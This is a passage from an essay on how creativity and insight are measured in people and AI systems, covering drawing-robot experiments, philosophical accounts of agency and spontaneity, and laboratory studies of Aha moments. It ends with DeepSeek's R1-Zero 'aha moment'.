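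Separate groups would rate novelty, surprise, quality and overall creativity, so that nobody's answer to one question could influence their answer to another. The novelty question should not mention the unexpected, and the surprise question should not mention meaning or usefulness. If surprise is redundant, novelty and surprise ratings will rise and fall together across all four types of story. If it is distinct, the dream ending should rate low on novelty and high on surprise, and the first story about the town should rate high on novelty and low on surprise.

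The researchers would also need to test whether surprise helps to predict creativity. They could fit a model that predicts creativity ratings from novelty and quality, then add surprise and check whether the predictions improve for stories not used to fit it. Surprise might be distinct from novelty but not help. For example, the dream ending could astonish readers who still find it lazy. If surprise didn't improve the predictions, a tester would have little reason to include it in a creativity score.

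Researchers could test model judges the same way, using the readers' guesses as the standard. A judge that recognises surprise should give higher scores to endings that fewer readers guessed, even when those endings are clichés.

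## Drawing robots and software agents: perceived and actual agency

Observers can easily be wrong about a machine's agency, since they may credit it with choices it never made. Readers can hardly be wrong about whether an ending surprised them, because surprise is their own reaction. An experiment at Aalto University in Finland tested how people rate creativity when they may misjudge agency.

### Watching a robot draw

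In *From Product to Producer*, Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to rate the creativity of still-life drawings from 0 to 100. Each drawing showed an artificial plant, a toy animal and two pieces of artificial fruit. The researchers told participants that robots had made the drawings autonomously.

Participants rated six drawings, two at each of three stages. For the first two, they saw only the finished drawings and photographs of the objects they depicted. For the next two, they also watched videos of the lines appearing, filmed from below a transparent table to keep the robot out of sight. For the last two, they watched the robots draw. A camera pointed at the real objects, and the researchers explained that each robot used it to observe the scene before drawing its own interpretation.

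| What participants saw | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|
| Drawing | 48.3 |
| Drawing and its making | 52.8 |
| Drawing, its making and the robot | 58.5 |

Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.031 and p = 0.014) and together came to about half a standard deviation. "The more people saw, the more creative they judged it to be," Christian Guckelsberger, the senior author, says in Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*.

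But the robots were reproducing a human artist's drawings from a script, without interpreting anything. Only two participants voiced even vague suspicions. One robot paused noticeably between drawing commands, and some participants believed it was thinking.

The robots made no artistic decisions, so their actual agency stayed at zero while the ratings rose. The rise must reflect what participants believed or felt about what they were watching, and perceived agency is a likely explanation. In interviews, most participants associated creativity with personal expression, such as emphasising or leaving out parts of the scene. A robot drawing in front of the objects would have seemed to be making such choices.

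However, the questionnaire had no direct question about agency, and other explanations are possible. Earlier experiments had found that people rate paintings more highly if they believe the paintings took more effort. Participants also all went through the stages in the same order, so they might have become more generous as they got used to the task. Pennanen and colleagues chose this order because anyone who had already seen a robot could not have judged a drawing on its own. They suggest using a separate group for each stage in later studies.

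It would also help to tell half the participants at the start that the robots were copying a person's work. If those participants' ratings rose just as much, the robots' perceived agency could not be the main reason.

The robot's appearance mattered less than the researchers had expected. The two robots were a simple pen plotter and a shiny white arm with six joints. Participants found the arm more likeable and lifelike but rated its drawings slightly less creative (52.0, compared with 54.4 for the plotter), though this difference was not significant. They considered the two robots equally intelligent. Seeing a robot draw seems to have affected the ratings more than the kind of body it had.

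*How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) proposed this design, which varies how much of the same system people can see. If judges watch one program at work and see only the output of another, the first has an advantage that may be unrelated to its creativity. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and some developers deliberately stage the process, for example by showing a simulated hand painting a portrait.

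### Whether creativity requires an agent

If the researchers had revealed the script before the final rating, many participants would presumably have given the artist the credit. Philosophers who hold that creativity requires agency would agree with those participants.

Besides the accidentally spilled paint, Gaut gives an example that involves no person. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which may be unique and valuable, but we don't call the earth's crust creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern when viewed from high above. The snowboarder is an agent who acted intentionally but did not intend to make the pattern. So on this view, it isn't enough for an agent to have caused the result.

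In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes offer three arguments for the agency requirement, and acknowledge that none is conclusive by itself. One is based on how people justify their judgements. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative and Phil asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to express. Her reasons are about the process, so her judgement was at least partly about the process too. This seems right for Pollock, but Maggie might also be describing the technique to explain why the painting looks so different from earlier ones. In that case, the process would be evidence of novelty rather than a separate requirement.

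Another argument is that it sounds contradictory to say *Guernica* is creative but nobody is responsible for it. Paul and Stokes explain this by pointing out that "creative" is a term of praise, and we praise people only for things they are responsible for. But it may also sound contradictory because, until recently, almost everything we called creative came from people.

Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine two worlds that contain things like our artworks and technologies. In one, these things simply appear when needed. In the other, the inhabitants produce them by instinct, as easily as we breathe. They hold that neither world contains creativity. Someone who doubts that creativity requires agency might not share this intuition about the second world, especially if the inhabitants' instincts kept producing new solutions to new problems.

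If the requirement is correct, anyone who calls a product creative is also assuming something about how it came about. Suppose you call an attractive arrangement of stones on a beach creative. You would have to take this back if you learned that waves had put them there, though you could still find the arrangement beautiful. The participants in the robot experiment learned about the script only after the last rating, so the results don't show whether they would have taken back their ratings.

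Stokes and Paul try something similar on their readers in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. They present a series of images by an "up-and-coming visual artist" and then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the images arresting or serene, but to credit the creativity to the programmers and users. This prediction would be easy to test by collecting ratings before and after the reveal.

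### Judging creativity by outputs

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that creativity lies in the work as people experience it, not in the process that produced it. *Creativity Without Agency* (2023) challenges the traditional idea that a creative product's value depends on an agent having made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden and Rudolf Arnheim have been willing to call natural things such as trees and evolutionary processes creative, which implies that creativity doesn't require agency.

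Other positions fall in between. Gaut holds that creative making requires "flair", which involves acting with a purpose, understanding the field, and evaluating the work along the way. In *Can AI create with flair?*, Helliwell argues that someone can have skill without understanding, and considers whether flair could exist without an agent. If it could, a program might meet a process requirement through skill alone, and testers would not have to decide whether the program understands anything.

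Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi try to accommodate both sides in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026) by distinguishing two kinds of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on observable results, which must be new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity also depends on the process, the maker, and how the maker and its surroundings influence each other, so a system could have functionalist creativity without it.

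They point out that functionalist creativity can appear in a single step of a process as well as in the final product. A chef might invent a new way of cutting carrots but still serve an ordinary stew, and someone who only tasted the stew would miss the invention.

Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that AI agents are already creative in the functionalist sense, though only in combinational and exploratory ways. They doubt that agents can transform a field, because the underlying model predicts text from patterns in human language. They are inferring what agents can produce from how the system works, and the only way to check that inference is to look at what agents produce.

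### What agents may lack

Franceschelli and Musolesi credit agents with two abilities that a language model lacks when used alone. An agent can evaluate a draft and keep working on it, and it can respond to its environment, including other agents. But they argue that agents are not creative in the ontological sense, because agents lack intrinsic motivation, continual learning and intentionality.

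Intrinsic motivation means being interested in a task for its own sake. Franceschelli and Musolesi call it an essential part of the creative process, but agents usually work on tasks that someone else has given them. The evidence from people is mixed. In a classic experiment, children produced less creative drawings when researchers offered them a prize, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a study in which students wrote more creative story titles when offered money. The inventor Paul MacCready said he took up human-powered flight because he needed prize money to pay off his debts. Gaut argues from such cases that intrinsic motivation may help people be creative but isn't required for creativity. If he is right, a lack of intrinsic motivation doesn't rule out creativity in machines.

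Researchers can also reward a program for exploring unfamiliar situations. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that this only approximates intrinsic motivation, because the program is still responding to incentives. They may be right, but the fact that the program's curiosity came from outside isn't enough to show it, since people did not choose their own curiosity either.

Continual learning would let each project change how an agent approaches the next. An agent can already save notes or tools and use them later, but Franceschelli and Musolesi object that the model processing them stays the same. Their objection seems more relevant to a creative career than to a single creative act, since someone with severe amnesia who wrote a good poem and then forgot it would still have written it.

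The third gap, intentionality, is the closest to agency. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an agent passively follows a programmed routine and "cannot refuse to generate a response". This is true only in the narrow sense that a language model has to produce some text once a program calls it. That text can be a refusal to do the task. Models often decline requests, but developers train them to decline some kinds, so a refusal is not necessarily evidence of a choice.

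They also argue that all three gaps are linked to a lack of consciousness. In their view, a state can be intentional only if its owner could, at least in principle, experience it consciously. They hold that current AI systems are not conscious, and conclude that agents do not have intentions.

The claim that intentions require consciousness is contested, and assuming it makes intentionality very hard to test. Franceschelli and Musolesi also cite an argument that language models may lack consciousness because they lack continual learning. If both claims are right, the lack of continual learning would explain the lack of consciousness, which would explain the lack of intentions, so the three gaps would not be independent reasons to doubt that agents are creative.

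Yong Zeng's *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* uses a definition of intention that does not mention consciousness. Under this definition, a machine acts intentionally if it pursues a goal in an environment and responds to the consequences of its actions. The goal can come from outside the machine. This fits the definition of agency used here, which includes adopting a goal as well as setting one.

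We can test for this kind of intention by changing the situation. If someone had replaced the plant with a teapot, the Aalto robots would still have drawn a plant. An agent writing a program, by contrast, may read an error message and try another method. The definition is rather broad, since a thermostat also pursues a goal and responds to consequences. Zeng sets ten requirements for genuine creativity, including identifying what is wrong with a situation and revising the scope of the problem. A thermostat can't revise the scope of its problem, because it can't assess whether temperature is the right thing to control.

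### Measuring influence with empowerment

Another way to study agency without asking for ratings is to calculate how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the state it later observes, and I is the mutual information between them, or how many bits we learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its available actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach.

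A hypothetical agent on a three-by-three grid can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. If it walks into a wall, it stays put.

| Agent's position | Squares it can reach in one action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locked in one square | 1 | 0 bits |

Now suppose a wind blows the agent to a random square, whatever action the agent takes. It may visit all nine squares, but its empowerment is zero because knowing its action would not help us predict where it ends up.

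In 2017, Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton proposed using empowerment to study creative agency. They wanted to know whether a system could have its own reason for making something, so that the answer to "Why did you do that?" would not always lead back to the programmer. An agent that tries to increase its empowerment will move away from a corner, and may unlock a door or build a bridge if this gives it more options. Nobody has to give it those goals. A programmer still has to tell it to seek empowerment, though, so asking "why" enough times may still lead back to a person.

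The drawing robots' script allowed only one sequence of movements, so the scripted system had an empowerment of log₂ 1, or 0 bits, over the drawing. Its empowerment stayed at zero while the average creativity rating rose by ten points. But this result depends on counting the script as part of the system. The plotter without the script could have drawn a vast number of pictures, and whoever wrote the script chose which one it drew.

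Empowerment is less informative about language models. A program that can write any ten words from a list of 1,000 has 1,000¹⁰ possible outputs, or about 100 bits of empowerment if we count each output as a different state. It has the same empowerment even if it always chooses the words at random. Empowerment measures what an agent could affect, so we need other evidence to tell whether it has used its options to pursue a goal.

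### Agents without a task

One way to get such evidence is to give agents no task and see what they do, as Stefan Szeider did in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). The agents ran in a continuous cycle of reasoning and acting, with memory that lasted between cycles and feedback from their own earlier output. Szeider carried out 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google.

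Some agents carried out projects over many cycles, others investigated their own thought processes, and the rest developed theories about their own nature. An agent's behavior depended strongly on its model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

These agents chose their own topics, which counts against the idea that a language model can only pursue a goal someone has specified. However, the consistency within models suggests that training gave them strong default interests. People have lasting interests too, so consistency does not show that the agents made no choice. But as with GPT-5.4's repeated "quasar", it is hard to tell whether the agents were choosing or repeating a habit.

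A researcher could test how firmly the agents held their goals by interrupting a project, removing a tool the agent was relying on, or offering an easier topic. An agent that returned to the project and found another way to complete it would give better evidence of agency than one that switched to whatever appeared most recently in its memory. The setup also encouraged agents to keep doing something, so the experiment could not fully test whether they would start anything without a prompt.

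### Owners and agents on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to separate an agent's choices from those of the person who set it up. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people configure agents that then post and reply to each other. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 of these agents using data from January to June 2026, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53.

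The researchers measured the diversity of each agent's weekly output by the average semantic distance between its texts, as the Divergent Association Task does with single words. They also measured distinctiveness, which is how far an agent's texts were from the five most similar texts by other agents.

In a group of agents observed for at least eight weeks, diversity averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for human users of Reddit. Distinctiveness averaged 0.32 for the agents and 0.50 for the Reddit users. The agents also became more repetitive, with diversity falling by about 0.013 a week during the first four weeks. Nevertheless, 12.7% of all the agents studied ranked in the top fifth for both diversity and distinctiveness.

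Owners of more varied agents tended to care more about novelty and to supply a wider range of material. One owner had long conversations with an agent about books and culture, and described this as giving it "a library card". That agent ranked at the 98.8th percentile for diversity. Another owner, whose agent ranked at the 24.6th percentile, mainly wanted promotion and "didn't really care too much about what it was saying".

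However, agents with a narrow purpose were not always repetitive. A third owner used his agent for investment analysis but wanted it to raise points he had not considered, and it ranked at the 98.8th percentile for diversity.

Distinctiveness seemed to depend more on how unusual the material was. One owner whose agent ranked highly supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to give their agents something that isn't about AI. Agents given broad but familiar material could write varied posts that still resembled those of other agents.

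The survey partly supported the interviews. Among owners of agents with above-average diversity, 68.6% named originality as a main quality they looked for, compared with 38.9% of other owners. Nearly everyone in both groups had adjusted their agent, but owners in the first group were more likely to have made their latest change to the model settings, tools or sources of information (39.4% compared with 5.9%). The type of change seemed to matter more than how often owners made changes.

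These results don't prove that the owners caused the novelty. Lai and colleagues chose interviewees partly for their agents' novelty, and the survey covered only agents that were more distinctive than average. The agents ran on different models, and an agent with a narrow task will write less varied posts. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted or edited posts. A stronger test would randomly assign owners' material to otherwise identical agents and check whether the novelty of their posts depended on the material.

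Even so, a novel post on Moltbook is weak evidence of an agent's own agency. The owner may have chosen the purpose, supplied the unusual material and intervened when the agent became repetitive. The promotional agent said, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." This division of labour is plausible, but we can't rely on the agent's description, because the owner's instructions may have shaped that too.

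### Four questions about agency

Asking who made each kind of decision is more useful than asking whether a system has agency, because several people and machines can contribute to one result. The authorship of AI proofs is open to dispute for the same reason. The table applies four questions to some of the cases, with a human painter for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who selected the result? | Could the maker decline? |
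|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalto drawing robots | Researchers | Human artist | Researchers | No |
| Chess-puzzle booklet | Researchers | Mostly the models | Experienced players | No |
| Promotional agent on Moltbook | Owner | Mostly the agent, by its own account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Szeider's agents without a task | Agents, within a set cycle | Agents | Mostly the agents | Not tested |
| Painter working on commission | Client | Painter | Painter and client | Yes |

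We usually accept that a commissioned portrait can be creative, even though the painter did not choose the goal. Choosing the means and judging the result seem to matter more. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss an AI system as uncreative just because a person gave it a task.

Each question needs its own evidence. To find out who chose the goal, we can change the instructions and see whether the system still pursues the same goal. To find out who chose the means, we can block one method and see whether the system finds another. Records of rejected drafts can show who selected the result. If an agent produces a hundred designs and a person picks the best, the person has done some of the creative work, much as the chimpanzee's trainer did.

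The ability to decline is the hardest to test, because a refusal can be as automatic as compliance. A researcher could let an agent work on a long project, then offer it other tasks, some that would help the project and some that would hinder it, and tell it that it may decline any of them. An agent that refused at random, or refused only the kinds of request its developers had trained it to refuse, would show little agency. The evidence for agency would be stronger if the agent accepted difficult tasks that helped the project and declined easy ones that did not.

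## Word puzzles in the laboratory: how human insight is measured

Refusals and changed instructions are some evidence about a maker's agency, but they don't show whether an idea came unexpectedly. Psychologists study unexpected ideas in people by studying insight, usually with puzzles short enough for one person to try dozens in a session.

In a compound remote associates puzzle, people see three words and look for a fourth that forms a compound or familiar phrase with each. *“Aha” is right* (Salvi, Collier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "crab, pine, sauce". The answer is "apple", which makes crab apple, pineapple and apple sauce. One person might find it by listing words that follow "crab", such as "cake", "grass" and "meat", and testing each against "pine" and "sauce". Another might get nowhere for a while and then suddenly think of it. Psychologists call the first method analytic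 solving and the second insight. Both people write down the same word, so a tester needs other evidence to tell which method each one used.

### Wallas's stages and the stories behind them

Wallas's model of the creative process describes the sudden route in four stages. During preparation, a person studies the problem and tries the obvious approaches. During incubation, they set it aside and may make progress without knowing it. The answer appears during illumination, also called inspiration. They then check it during verification, which takes a second for "apple" but can take months for a mathematical idea.

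Wallas relied heavily on what scientists had said about their own discoveries. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an idea about non-Euclidean geometry came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. Such stories are weak evidence, because people tend to tell the memorable ones, often years later. A few may also be untrue. Nanay notes in *An experiential account of creativity* that a much-quoted letter in which Mozart describes ideas arriving in a carriage or after a good meal is probably a forgery. Historians also doubt August Kekulé's story of discovering the structure of benzene in a dream.

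The stages are not a fixed sequence either. Someone who solves the crab puzzle in four seconds has had no time to set it aside, but may still experience the answer as sudden.

### Feelings of warmth

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used a measure that doesn't rely on memory. While people worked on a problem, they repeatedly rated how close they felt to the solution, from cold to hot, as in the children's game. Some of the problems were algebra or other routine tasks with several steps. Others were insight problems, which usually require people to see the situation differently. A classic one asks when water lilies will cover half a lake, if they double in area every day and cover all of it on day 60. (The answer is day 59.)

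On routine problems, solvers' warmth ratings tended to rise gradually, for example 2, 3, 5, 6, before they found the answer. On insight problems, the ratings were more likely to stay flat, for example 2, 2, 2, 2, until they found it. People's feeling of whether they could solve a problem also predicted their success on algebra but not on insight problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this difference in experience.

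Warmth ratings come fairly close to measuring spontaneity, because they show whether the solver foresaw the result. But if the ratings stay flat, the solver may still have been making progress without noticing.

The pattern also doesn't always appear. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) asked 51 people to work out magic tricks from short videos. People reported insight in 29% of the 971 trials. Solutions reached with insight were more accurate than the others, and people were more confident in them, but the warmth ratings were no different.

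One possible reason is that the 1987 study compared types of problem, while this one compared people's reports about each solution. The same problem can be solved with or without insight. In the Chop Cup trick, a ball vanishes and reappears under a cup. One viewer may suddenly realise that there are two identical balls, while another may notice that the magician never really put the ball in his hand and work out the rest from there. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) therefore had people rate their experience on each problem, including surprise, pleasure and confidence, instead of assuming that certain problems always produce insight.

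### Are sudden answers more accurate?

Most researchers now ask people whether an answer came with an Aha moment. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, did this with remote associates and several other kinds of puzzle, giving people 15 seconds for each. According to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*, 93.7% of the answers people attributed to insight were correct, compared with 78.3% of those attributed to analysis. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) reports a larger gap for remote associates among 435 people, with averages of 63% for insight and 38% for analysis.

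Salvi and colleagues suggest that insight is all or nothing. The answer enters consciousness only when an unconscious process has finished, so a person who runs out of time has nothing to write. Someone working step by step can guess from partial results. In line with this, analytic solving led to relatively more wrong answers and fewer blanks than insight did.

If this explanation is right, the accuracy gap may reflect the time limit more than the quality of insight. Suppose that 17 of every 100 analytic answers were last-second guesses, all wrong. Leaving them out would raise the accuracy of analytic solving from 78% to 94% (78 of 83), and the gap would disappear. Researchers could test this by removing the time limit or by letting people mark an answer as a guess.

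### Brain recordings

Brain recordings suggest that people's labels correspond to a real difference. In 2004, Mark Jung-Beeman, John Kounios and colleagues recorded people solving remote associates puzzles. About 0.3 seconds before people reported an insight, electrodes on the scalp picked up a burst of fast activity over the right temporal lobe. This burst did not occur with other solutions. About a second before the burst, slower activity had increased over the back of the head, which the researchers interpreted as the brain briefly reducing visual input. Brain scans also showed more activity in the right temporal area when people solved puzzles by insight.

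It's less clear whether activity in the right temporal lobe causes insight. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (2017) reports that passing a weak current through the area did not significantly increase verbal insight. The current may have been too weak or slightly misplaced, so the result doesn't rule out a causal role.

In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) scanned 31 people as they tried to recognise objects in 120 high-contrast pictures. The pictures look like meaningless black and white blobs until the viewer suddenly sees an object, such as a spider or a doorknob. After each solution, people rated from 1 to 4 how sudden it was, how pleased they felt and how certain they were. The researchers added up the three ratings to get an insight score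 from 3 to 12.

The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after a picture appeared with the pattern when the person pressed the solution button. In two areas of the visual cortex that help us recognise objects, the pattern changed more when the insight score was higher. Five days later, the odds of remembering a solution were about twice as high if it had come with high rather than low insight.

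However, the combined score is a poor measure of spontaneity. A gradual solution that leaves someone delighted and certain scores 9 (1 + 4 + 4), and a completely sudden one that brings less pleasure and certainty might get the same total (4 + 2 + 3). Activity in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, rose with the total score, but this was mainly related to certainty. The score includes certainty, so its link with accuracy may also arise partly because confident people are often right.

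### False insights

Aha moments can also accompany wrong answers. Becker and colleagues divided the solutions into high and low insight, and 40.5% of the wrong ones were in the high group. Combined with their other figures, this suggests that roughly a quarter of high-insight answers were wrong, compared with about half of low-insight ones, so insight was a useful but imperfect sign that an answer was right.

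The feeling of insight can even carry over to something unrelated. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people unscrambled a word in claims such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals" before judging them. Solving the anagram made people more likely to believe the claim, whether or not it was true, and the effect was strongest when they had an Aha moment. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that people use the feeling of insight as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. This works well if the unconscious process behind the feeling is reliable, but here the feeling came from solving an anagram, which isn't evidence about metals.

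McGuinness and colleagues also tested whether insight is a better guide to the quality of an answer on some tasks than on others. They gave 100 people 30 remote associates puzzles and asked them for unusual uses of a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every answer, people rated their insight from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers correlated these ratings with the quality of the answers. The average correlation was 0.59 for the word puzzles, where an answer is right or wrong, but only 0.16 for the unusual uses, which two judges rated for creativity.

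People's ratings of their own ideas followed the feeling of insight much more closely than the judges' ratings did. When someone's insight rating for a use was 5 points higher, they rated its creativity about 1.35 points higher on a five-point scale, while the judges rated it only about 0.4 points higher. Some of this difference probably arises because people rated insight and creativity one after the other. But the difference still suggests that we shouldn't use the strength of an Aha moment to measure how good an idea is.

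### Ideas on an ordinary day

Puzzles that take a few seconds can't show how people come up with ideas for a screenplay or a theory. For *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) therefore asked professional writers and physicists to keep a diary. Each evening, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they'd had one, and what they were doing and thinking about when it came. The first study followed 98 people for two weeks, and the second followed 87 for one week.

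About 28% of the ideas in each study came while people were doing something unrelated to work, such as paying a bill, but in some of these cases they were still thinking about the problem. Gable and colleagues counted an idea as the product of mind wandering only if the person was neither working nor thinking about the problem. These ideas made up 19.9% of the total in the first study and 19.2% in the second.

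In both studies, people rated the creativity of their mind-wandering ideas within 0.02 points of their other ideas on a seven-point scale. The two kinds of idea did not differ significantly in importance either, and they held up equally well when people rated them again months later.

Ideas were more likely to come during mind wandering when people had been stuck. In the first study, 26.2% of the ideas that followed an impasse came this way, compared with 13.9% of those on problems where work had been going steadily. The difference was similar in the second study (19.7% and 9.2%). This fits Wallas's concept of incubation, but it doesn't show that setting a problem aside caused the solution, since people may be more likely to take a break when they are stuck.

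The diaries also show that Aha moments don't depend on a break. In the first study, 25.2% of the ideas that felt like Aha moments came during mind wandering, and the other three-quarters or so came while people were working or thinking about the problem. A tester who looked for insight only after an incubation period would miss most of it.

People initially rated their Aha ideas about one point higher for creativity than their other ideas. McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed the first study to see how these ratings changed after six months.

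| Ideas | Creativity on the day (1–7) | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without Aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without Aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the ratings of the writers' Aha ideas fell. McGuinness and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work. A physicist's problem often has one right answer, as a word puzzle does, while a writer has no such check, and the excitement of a sudden idea may mislead them. This is plausible and agrees with their laboratory results. But the writers' Aha ideas also had the highest first rating, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time.

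All these figures depend on what people remembered at the end of the day. A writer who had thought about a plot while washing up might remember only the moment the answer came and report that it came from nowhere.

### Kronfeldner: independence from what came before

Kronfeldner offers an explanation of why suddenness should matter for creativity, which measuring how often ideas come suddenly doesn't provide. The account, first set out in *Creativity Naturalized* (2009), defines creativity by two kinds of partial independence. Originality, which corresponds to personal novelty, is partial independence from an original that the maker could have copied, so a person who memorised "apple" from a puzzle book lacks it. Spontaneity is partial independence from the maker's own earlier knowledge, which is missing when someone finds "apple" by testing every word that follows "crab".

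Some philosophers go further and argue that a genuinely new idea can't result from earlier causes. If determinism is true, they say, a being that knew every cause could have predicted the idea, so it was never really new. Kronfeldner replies that this makes creativity either too rare or too common. If everything people do has natural causes, nobody is creative, though we agree that some people are. If people have a special freedom from causes, presumably everyone has it, and everyone is creative in the same sense.

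Freedom from all causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for creativity. Originality and spontaneity require independence only from particular causes. And someone who votes for a party in an election may be acting freely but has not had a creative idea.

Kekulé's dream of a snake biting its own tail shows how this works. Kekulé had studied architecture before chemistry, which may have helped him picture structures, and he might have seen snakes at a zoo. Even if these influences fully determined the dream, they don't make the idea less creative, because they had nothing to do with benzene. His knowledge of chemistry and his search for benzene's structure made the discovery more likely but weren't sufficient for it. The rest came by coincidence from outside the problem. Kronfeldner knows the story may be false and uses it only as an illustration.

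By this standard, remote associates puzzles are a weak test of spontaneity. Nobody can solve the crab puzzle without already knowing about crab apples, pineapples and apple sauce, and a program could solve it by searching a dictionary. A better test would find out what people know and which methods they use, and then vary something outside the problem. For instance, researchers could show a randomly chosen half of the participants a picture of an orchard before the puzzle. If more of that group found "apple", the picture must have helped some of them.

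### Nanay: the experience of a new possibility

Nanay distinguishes creative from uncreative thinking by how people experience it. Creative ideas can come from combining old ones, from changing the rules of a conceptual space, or from other processes, and Nanay doubts that these share a mechanism. In all of them, the person experiences the idea as something they had not taken to be possible before. The experience must also be accurate, and the person must not experience the idea as learned from someone else.

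According to a well-known story, Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber by dropping all sorts of substances into liquid rubber, including cream cheese, until sulphur worked. If he had simply tried everything in the laboratory in turn, sulphur was already on the list of possibilities, and the discovery was mechanical. But if he had run out of ideas and then thought of sulphur, it was creative. The product is the same in both cases, and Nanay argues that we don't know enough about what happened to decide which it was.

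This account explains why creative ideas often seem to happen to us, because we now have an idea that didn't seem possible a moment ago. It also explains why hearing a friend's clever solution can feel much like finding it ourselves. This is a problem for Aha ratings, since someone who gives up and hears the answer "apple" may have the feeling without having solved the puzzle.

Ratings of suddenness, pleasure and certainty don't directly measure the experience that Nanay describes. To measure it, researchers would need to ask people to write down each word as they considered it, and then to say whether the solution felt like a new possibility. They could then check whether the solution was already on the person's list. If someone says that "apple" had never occurred to them but wrote it down two minutes earlier, they are mistaken about their own experience of novelty.

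The two accounts agree on many cases, but not on all of them.

| How the solver reaches "apple" | Creative for Kronfeldner? | Creative for Nanay? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers it from a puzzle book, but has forgotten the book | No | No |
| Tests every word that follows "crab" | No | No |
| Smells a neighbour's pie and suddenly thinks of it | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks of it suddenly after an unnoticed search through familiar words | Doubtful | Yes |
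| Is a program without experiences, and finds it through an influence from outside the problem | Possibly | No |

Nanay accepts that computers could produce original things but thinks they can be creative only if they have experiences. Kronfeldner's account is easier to apply to machines, because researchers can investigate what influenced an idea without knowing whether its maker experienced anything.

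### A special process or an unnoticed search?

Many sudden answers may come from a search that the person didn't notice. Kronfeldner discusses an early theory of Simonton's in which creative ideas come from a special unconscious process that combines thoughts by chance. She objects that this process is so hidden that researchers can hardly test whether it exists. The alternative is that insight comes from ordinary abilities, such as memory, analogy and perception, working together quickly and partly outside awareness. On this view, people can't explain how they got an idea because they didn't notice the steps.

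Psychologists who attribute insight to ordinary mental processes disagree about which ones matter. Some emphasise unconscious changes in how a person represents the problem, such as seeing two balls in the Chop Cup trick instead of one. Others emphasise conscious monitoring of progress, which leads people to abandon an approach that isn't working. Both processes could contribute to the same solution.

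The laboratory measures don't rule out a special process, but none of them requires one. Flat warmth ratings show only a lack of awareness. The burst of brain activity before an insight could mark the moment when an ordinary search succeeds. Becker and colleagues found that the brain's representation of a picture changed between the start and the solution, but they couldn't tell whether it changed all at once or gradually, and they cite earlier work that suggests a more continuous change. (A similar question arises when a language model's reasoning trace suddenly changes direction.)

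Experiments by Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman give some direct evidence that people can make progress on a puzzle without noticing. After people failed to solve a remote associates puzzle, the researchers briefly showed them the answer, and they read it aloud faster than an unrelated word. The effect was stronger when the answer appeared on the left, where the right half of the brain receives it first. People had apparently begun to retrieve the answer from memory before they were aware of it. Seeing the three words is enough to start this retrieval, so a person who reports that "apple" came from nowhere may have been getting closer to it before it came to mind.

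## DeepSeek's "aha moment": testing reasoning models for insight

A reasoning model writes out its steps as it works, so a sudden idea might be easier to catch in its trace than in a person's report. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an apparent example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero was looking for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where a is greater than 1:

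√(a − √(a + x)) = x

R1-Zero squared both sides, rearranged and squared again, which gave an equation containing x⁴. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to re-evaluate its solution step by step.

The published excerpt doesn't contain a new idea. After the interruption, R1-Zero went back to the original equation, squared both sides and considered squaring them again, as it had before. A person's insight might be that the equation with x⁴ is a quadratic in a. Solving it for a gives x² + x + 1 or x² − x, and the rest is easy. The excerpt stops before the answer, so we can't tell whether the interruption helped.

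### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

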